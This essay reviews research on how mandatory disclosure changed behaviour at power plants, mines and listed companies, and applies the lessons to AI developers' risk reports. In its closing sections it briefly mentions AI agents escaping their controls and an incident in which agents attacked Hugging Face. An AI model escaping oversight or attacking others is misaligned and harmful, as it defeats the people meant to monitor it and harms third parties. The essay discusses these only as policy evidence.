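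*The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) uses data from 2004 to 2018 on about 2,000 fossil-fuel power plants. The plants' emissions data were already public before the reporting programme began, but finding and cleaning them took a lot of work. The study therefore measures the effect of making information prominent and easy to use. Carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity fell by 7.1% at plants in the programme compared with plants outside it. Other versions of the calculation gave falls ranging from just under 4% to just over 10%.

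Rates fell by 9.9% at plants with publicly traded owners and 6% at the rest, a gap that could be due to chance. The difference was clearer between plants owned by companies in the S&P 500 index of large US companies, which cut their rates by 14%, and other plants, which cut theirs by 5.6%. This suggests that pressure from shareholders added to the effect but wasn't the only cause.

Cheap natural gas may instead explain the improvement. Much of it seems to have come from coal and oil plants that changed fuel, and gas became much cheaper relative to coal in those years. Yang and colleagues reply that gas prices gave a plant just above 25,000 tons no more reason to switch than a plant just below. That would be a strong answer if they had compared only plants near the threshold, but their main estimate includes plants of all sizes.

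Companies also seem to have shifted some emissions to plants outside the reporting programme. Among companies with plants both inside and outside it, emission rates at the plants that didn't report rose by 25% to 56%, with no significant change across each company as a whole.

This plausibly happened, but the size of the effect is doubtful. Companies with no reporting plants supplied only about 7% of the company records, so the comparison group was very small. The threshold also limits how much a company can hide, because a plant must start reporting at 25,000 tons. At constant output, a plant whose rate rose by 56% could add only about 9,000 tons a year before it had to report. By comparison, a reporting plant of average output that made the average cut would save about 78,000 tons.

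Other research on the same programme also found improvements. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2019) found that industrial facilities cut their emissions by 7.9% after their data became public, apparently because they could compare themselves with their peers and worried about future laws. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues found that companies in the programme improved their carbon intensity more than other companies did, but did not improve their total emissions more. Tan, Luo and Su's *Mandatory GHG Disclosure and Corporate Emissions*, which uses evidence from several countries, is more encouraging about hidden emissions, as it found that emissions in companies' supply chains fell too.

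### Mine safety

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a clause in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about finance. The clause required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, to list their safety violations in quarterly and annual financial reports. If an inspector found an imminent danger, the owner also had to announce it within four business days. The mine safety regulator already published the same information on its website, usually within a day.

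*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared about 2,700 mines under this rule with more than 23,000 whose owners weren't registered with the SEC. Citations for safety violations per hour of inspection fell by 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work for at least a week fell by 13%.

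Inspectors might have gone easier on companies that now had to publish their violations. If they had done so by relabelling serious violations as minor ones, which stay out of the financial reports, minor citations should have risen, but those fell too. To test whether public anger after the disaster had affected well-known companies more, Christensen and colleagues looked at a 2006 safety law that followed another mining disaster and applied to every mine. The two groups of mines responded to it in much the same way.

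Alongside the improvement, coal mines under the rule produced 7.1% less per hour of work, relative to other mines, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

Republishing violations in financial reports made mines safer, even though the information was already on the regulator's website. The website listed individual mines, often under the name of a subsidiary, while the financial reports listed all of a company's violations under its own name. Investors appear to have noticed the reports. A company's share price fell by an average of 2% after it first announced an imminent-danger order, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that advertised socially responsible investing. Before the law, when these orders appeared only on the website, share prices didn't measurably react. The share-price evidence is statistically weaker than the evidence on injuries.

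The clause required both scheduled and event-triggered reports, so the study can't show how much each contributed. About three quarters of the companies made no urgent announcement in the first four years, so only scheduled reports fell due for them. However, they may have improved safety partly to avoid having to make an urgent announcement.

### Company accounts in the United States

Frequent reporting can also discourage worthwhile spending. The SEC has required annual accounts since 1934, half-yearly accounts since 1955 and quarterly accounts since 1970. Some stock exchanges required frequent reports earlier, so many companies were already reporting quarterly when the SEC made it compulsory.

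Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2017), in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, examined 545 cases in which the SEC or an exchange made a company report more often. They matched each company with one of similar size and industry that already reported quarterly. After the change, annual investment in buildings, machinery and other fixed assets fell by 1.5% to 1.9% of total assets relative to the matched companies, and the drop lasted at least five years. This was a large drop, since companies in the wider sample invested an average of 8.6% of their assets this way each year.

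Kraft and colleagues conclude that much of the fall in investment came from short-termism. A new factory may lower profits for several quarters before it raises them, and investors who see only the early results may mistake a good project for a bad one. A manager who cares about the share price may therefore decide against building it. Investment fell mainly in industries where it takes a long time to pay off, and the companies' productivity and sales growth also declined. If the new reports had instead stopped managers from wasting money, productivity should have risen.

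Related research found that fund managers also became more short-sighted when they had to disclose their own investments more often, according to *More Frequent Reports Hurt Firms, Shareholders*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business.

Kraft and colleagues cite earlier research on the same period, which found that more frequent financial reporting also made it cheaper for companies to raise money. Investors may have felt better informed, even as managers became less willing to spend on projects that would take years to pay off.

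### Why Britain was different

Britain required listed companies to publish statements between their half-yearly accounts from 2007 until 2014. *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2019) compared companies that had to start doing this with companies that already did so voluntarily. It found no significant effect on spending on equipment, research or intangible assets. When the duty ended, only 9% of companies stopped reporting quarterly, and those companies didn't invest significantly more afterwards.

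The content of the reports best explains the contrast with the United States. American companies had to publish full accounts, including a profit figure for investors to judge. British companies could describe their main events and general financial position in words, and only 4% of the statements from companies new to quarterly reporting gave both sales and earnings. Without a quarterly profit figure, managers had less reason to fear that a long project would make one quarter look bad.

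Nallareddy and colleagues tested this explanation by looking only at companies that did publish figures, and again found no effect on investment. This weakens the explanation only slightly, because so few of the newly covered companies gave figures. Their comparison group was also changing, as the share of voluntary reporters giving both sales and earnings fell from 52% in 2005 to 19% in 2010. The American and British studies also cover different periods. The American study ends in the 1970s and the British one includes the 2008 financial crisis, although leaving out the worst years didn't change the British result.

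The regulator had accepted a general description as enough, and many companies that had voluntarily published more took advantage of this by cutting back. This was a harmful side effect in itself. However, the share of all companies that published forecasts of their annual sales or earnings rose from 28% to 50%, so investors did not clearly lose information overall.

### The American debate in 2026

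The United States may soon reverse part of its 1970 rule. On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies file interim accounts every six months instead of every quarter (Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*, 2026). Companies would choose once a year, and the half-yearly form would require the same kinds of information as the quarterly one (National Law Review, *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies*, 2026). The SEC estimated total savings of more than $200 million a year and was still reviewing comments in August (Los Angeles Times, *Proposed Rules Could Decrease Reporting Requirements For Public Companies*, 2026).

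Supporters argue that the change would reduce companies' focus on short-term results. Opponents worry that small investors would get news later than professionals who can buy other data, according to The Daily Upside's *SEC Is Revamping Earnings Season. Will Companies Really Ditch Quarterly Reports?*. Kraft and colleagues' results support the SEC's reasoning, but Britain's experience suggests that the effect on investment could be small.

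*Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism* describes a recent experiment in which people made investment decisions under different reporting schedules. Frequent reports made them modestly more short-sighted and didn't stop them from investing too much. Non-binding statements of their plans reduced overinvestment, but only when reports were infrequent. Experiments greatly simplify business, but this one gives some reason to combine advance notice of plans with fewer reports on results.

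If the SEC adopts its proposal to let companies report semiannually instead of quarterly, researchers will struggle to measure the effect because companies will choose whether to switch. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting* predicts that most large and medium-sized companies will keep reporting quarterly. In Britain, companies that stopped quarterly reporting were more likely to be small or to have published no forecasts. Any later difference in investment between companies that switch and those that don't might come from the kind of company that switches rather than from less frequent reporting.

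### Acting before the report

The most direct evidence for the anticipation effect comes from managers. Kraft and colleagues cite a survey in which 78% of finance chiefs said they would sacrifice some of their company's value to meet a quarterly earnings target. They also quote Paul Polman, who ended quarterly reporting at the consumer goods company Unilever in 2009. Polman said managers there no longer discussed whether to postpone a brand launch by a month or two because of quarterly commitments. He was defending his own decision, but if his account is accurate, scheduled reporting had been affecting the timing of product releases.

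The statistical evidence is less direct, because a mine owner might improve safety either because it expects investors to read the next report or because they reacted badly to the last one. The studies measure outcomes over one or two years, which is too long to show whether companies rushed to make changes just before a deadline. They found no measurable change in behavior at the mines or the American companies before the new duties began, though some companies adopted quarterly accounts up to three years before the 1970 rule, while the SEC was still discussing it.

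### What AI risk reports lack

Reporting seems to change behaviour most when it produces public numbers that people can compare and that owners, customers or lawmakers are likely to react to.

| Reports | Comparable number | Public | Who might react | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant emissions | Yes | Yes | Shareholders, lawmakers | Emission rates down 7.1% |
| Mine safety records | Yes | Yes | Shareholders, funds | Serious injuries down 13% |
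| US company accounts | Yes | Yes | Shareholders | Investment down by 1.5% to 1.9% of assets |
| British interim statements | Rarely | Yes | Shareholders | No significant change in investment |
| California's AI risk summaries | Not required | No | State officials | Nobody has measured it |

A few studies can't establish that all three conditions are necessary. The British statements are the only measured case in the table that lacked one of the conditions, and they differed from the American accounts in other ways too. The closest evidence on confidential reports is Tomar's finding that measuring emissions without publishing the figures didn't seem to reduce emissions. But Yang and colleagues note that Tomar had only one year of data from before publication, so facilities had little time to act on what they had measured.

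Catastrophic AI risk is also hard to turn into a useful number. Mine injuries are common enough for researchers to compare their rates, but every AI developer could report zero catastrophes each quarter until the first one happened. Ratings such as "low" and "very low" don't solve this problem, because each company assigns them by its own method.

Developers could count warning signs instead, such as the number of times an AI agent escapes its controls. That would be more informative, but a company that monitors its agents closely will find more escapes than one that doesn't. In the mining study, government inspectors found the violations, and the researchers divided the number of violations by the hours of inspection. A fair comparison of AI developers would similarly need outsiders to test each company's systems and report the number of failures per hour of testing.

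Even if California published its confidential summaries, investors might not discourage risk-taking. Many investors want AI models to be more capable, whereas few want mines to be more dangerous, so a report that a model can do much of a researcher's work could raise the developer's share price. Investors would be less likely to reward the company for taking risks if the report gave figures on failures and safeguards instead.

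A confidential report might still influence the decisions of the people who have to sign it. Christensen and colleagues suggest that the mining rule directed managers' attention to safety because top executives had to certify the financial reports every quarter. They didn't measure this effect separately, but it wouldn't depend on publication. California could require a senior executive to sign each summary without making any of it public.

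The side effects in other industries could also appear in AI. A developer could keep risky work on models just below a computing threshold, much as power companies seem to have let emission rates rise at plants that didn't have to report. A lenient legal minimum could lead companies that now publish detailed risk reports to publish less, as happened in Britain. Frequent public scores could lead safety teams to favour fixes that show up by the next quarter over research that takes years.

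### What a study of AI developers would need

Studies like these would be hard to do on AI companies. The mining study covered about 26,000 mines, while the 2024 US rule would have covered an estimated 15 AI companies at most. The largest developers are subject to largely the same state laws, and smaller companies outside those laws differ from them in many other ways. Developers also copy one another's safety practices, so a rule could change the behaviour of companies it doesn't cover, which would make its effect look smaller.

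Researchers could compare models instead of companies. If a developer had several models just above and just below a computing threshold, researchers could check whether it tested the covered models for longer or fixed more of their flaws before release. They would also need to examine the developer's work as a whole, because Yang and colleagues' results for individual plants looked much better than their results for whole companies.

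Varying the due dates would probably make a better test. A state could assign each company's filing month at random, so that some reported in January, others in February and the rest in March. With ten companies filing quarterly, there would be 40 deadlines a year. Researchers could see whether safety fixes, extra monitoring and postponed releases were more common in the weeks before a company's own deadline than at other companies in the same weeks. An industry-wide alarm, such as the one after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, would affect all the companies at once, so it would be less likely to distort the result. The test would miss any increase in care that lasted all year, and ten companies is still a very small sample.

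The researchers would need confidential access to records of when each company found a problem, who decided what to do and when the change took effect. They would need the same records from before the reporting duty began. If companies started logging their fixes only when the law required it, even a reporting rule that had no effect would appear to have caused a sudden increase in safety work.
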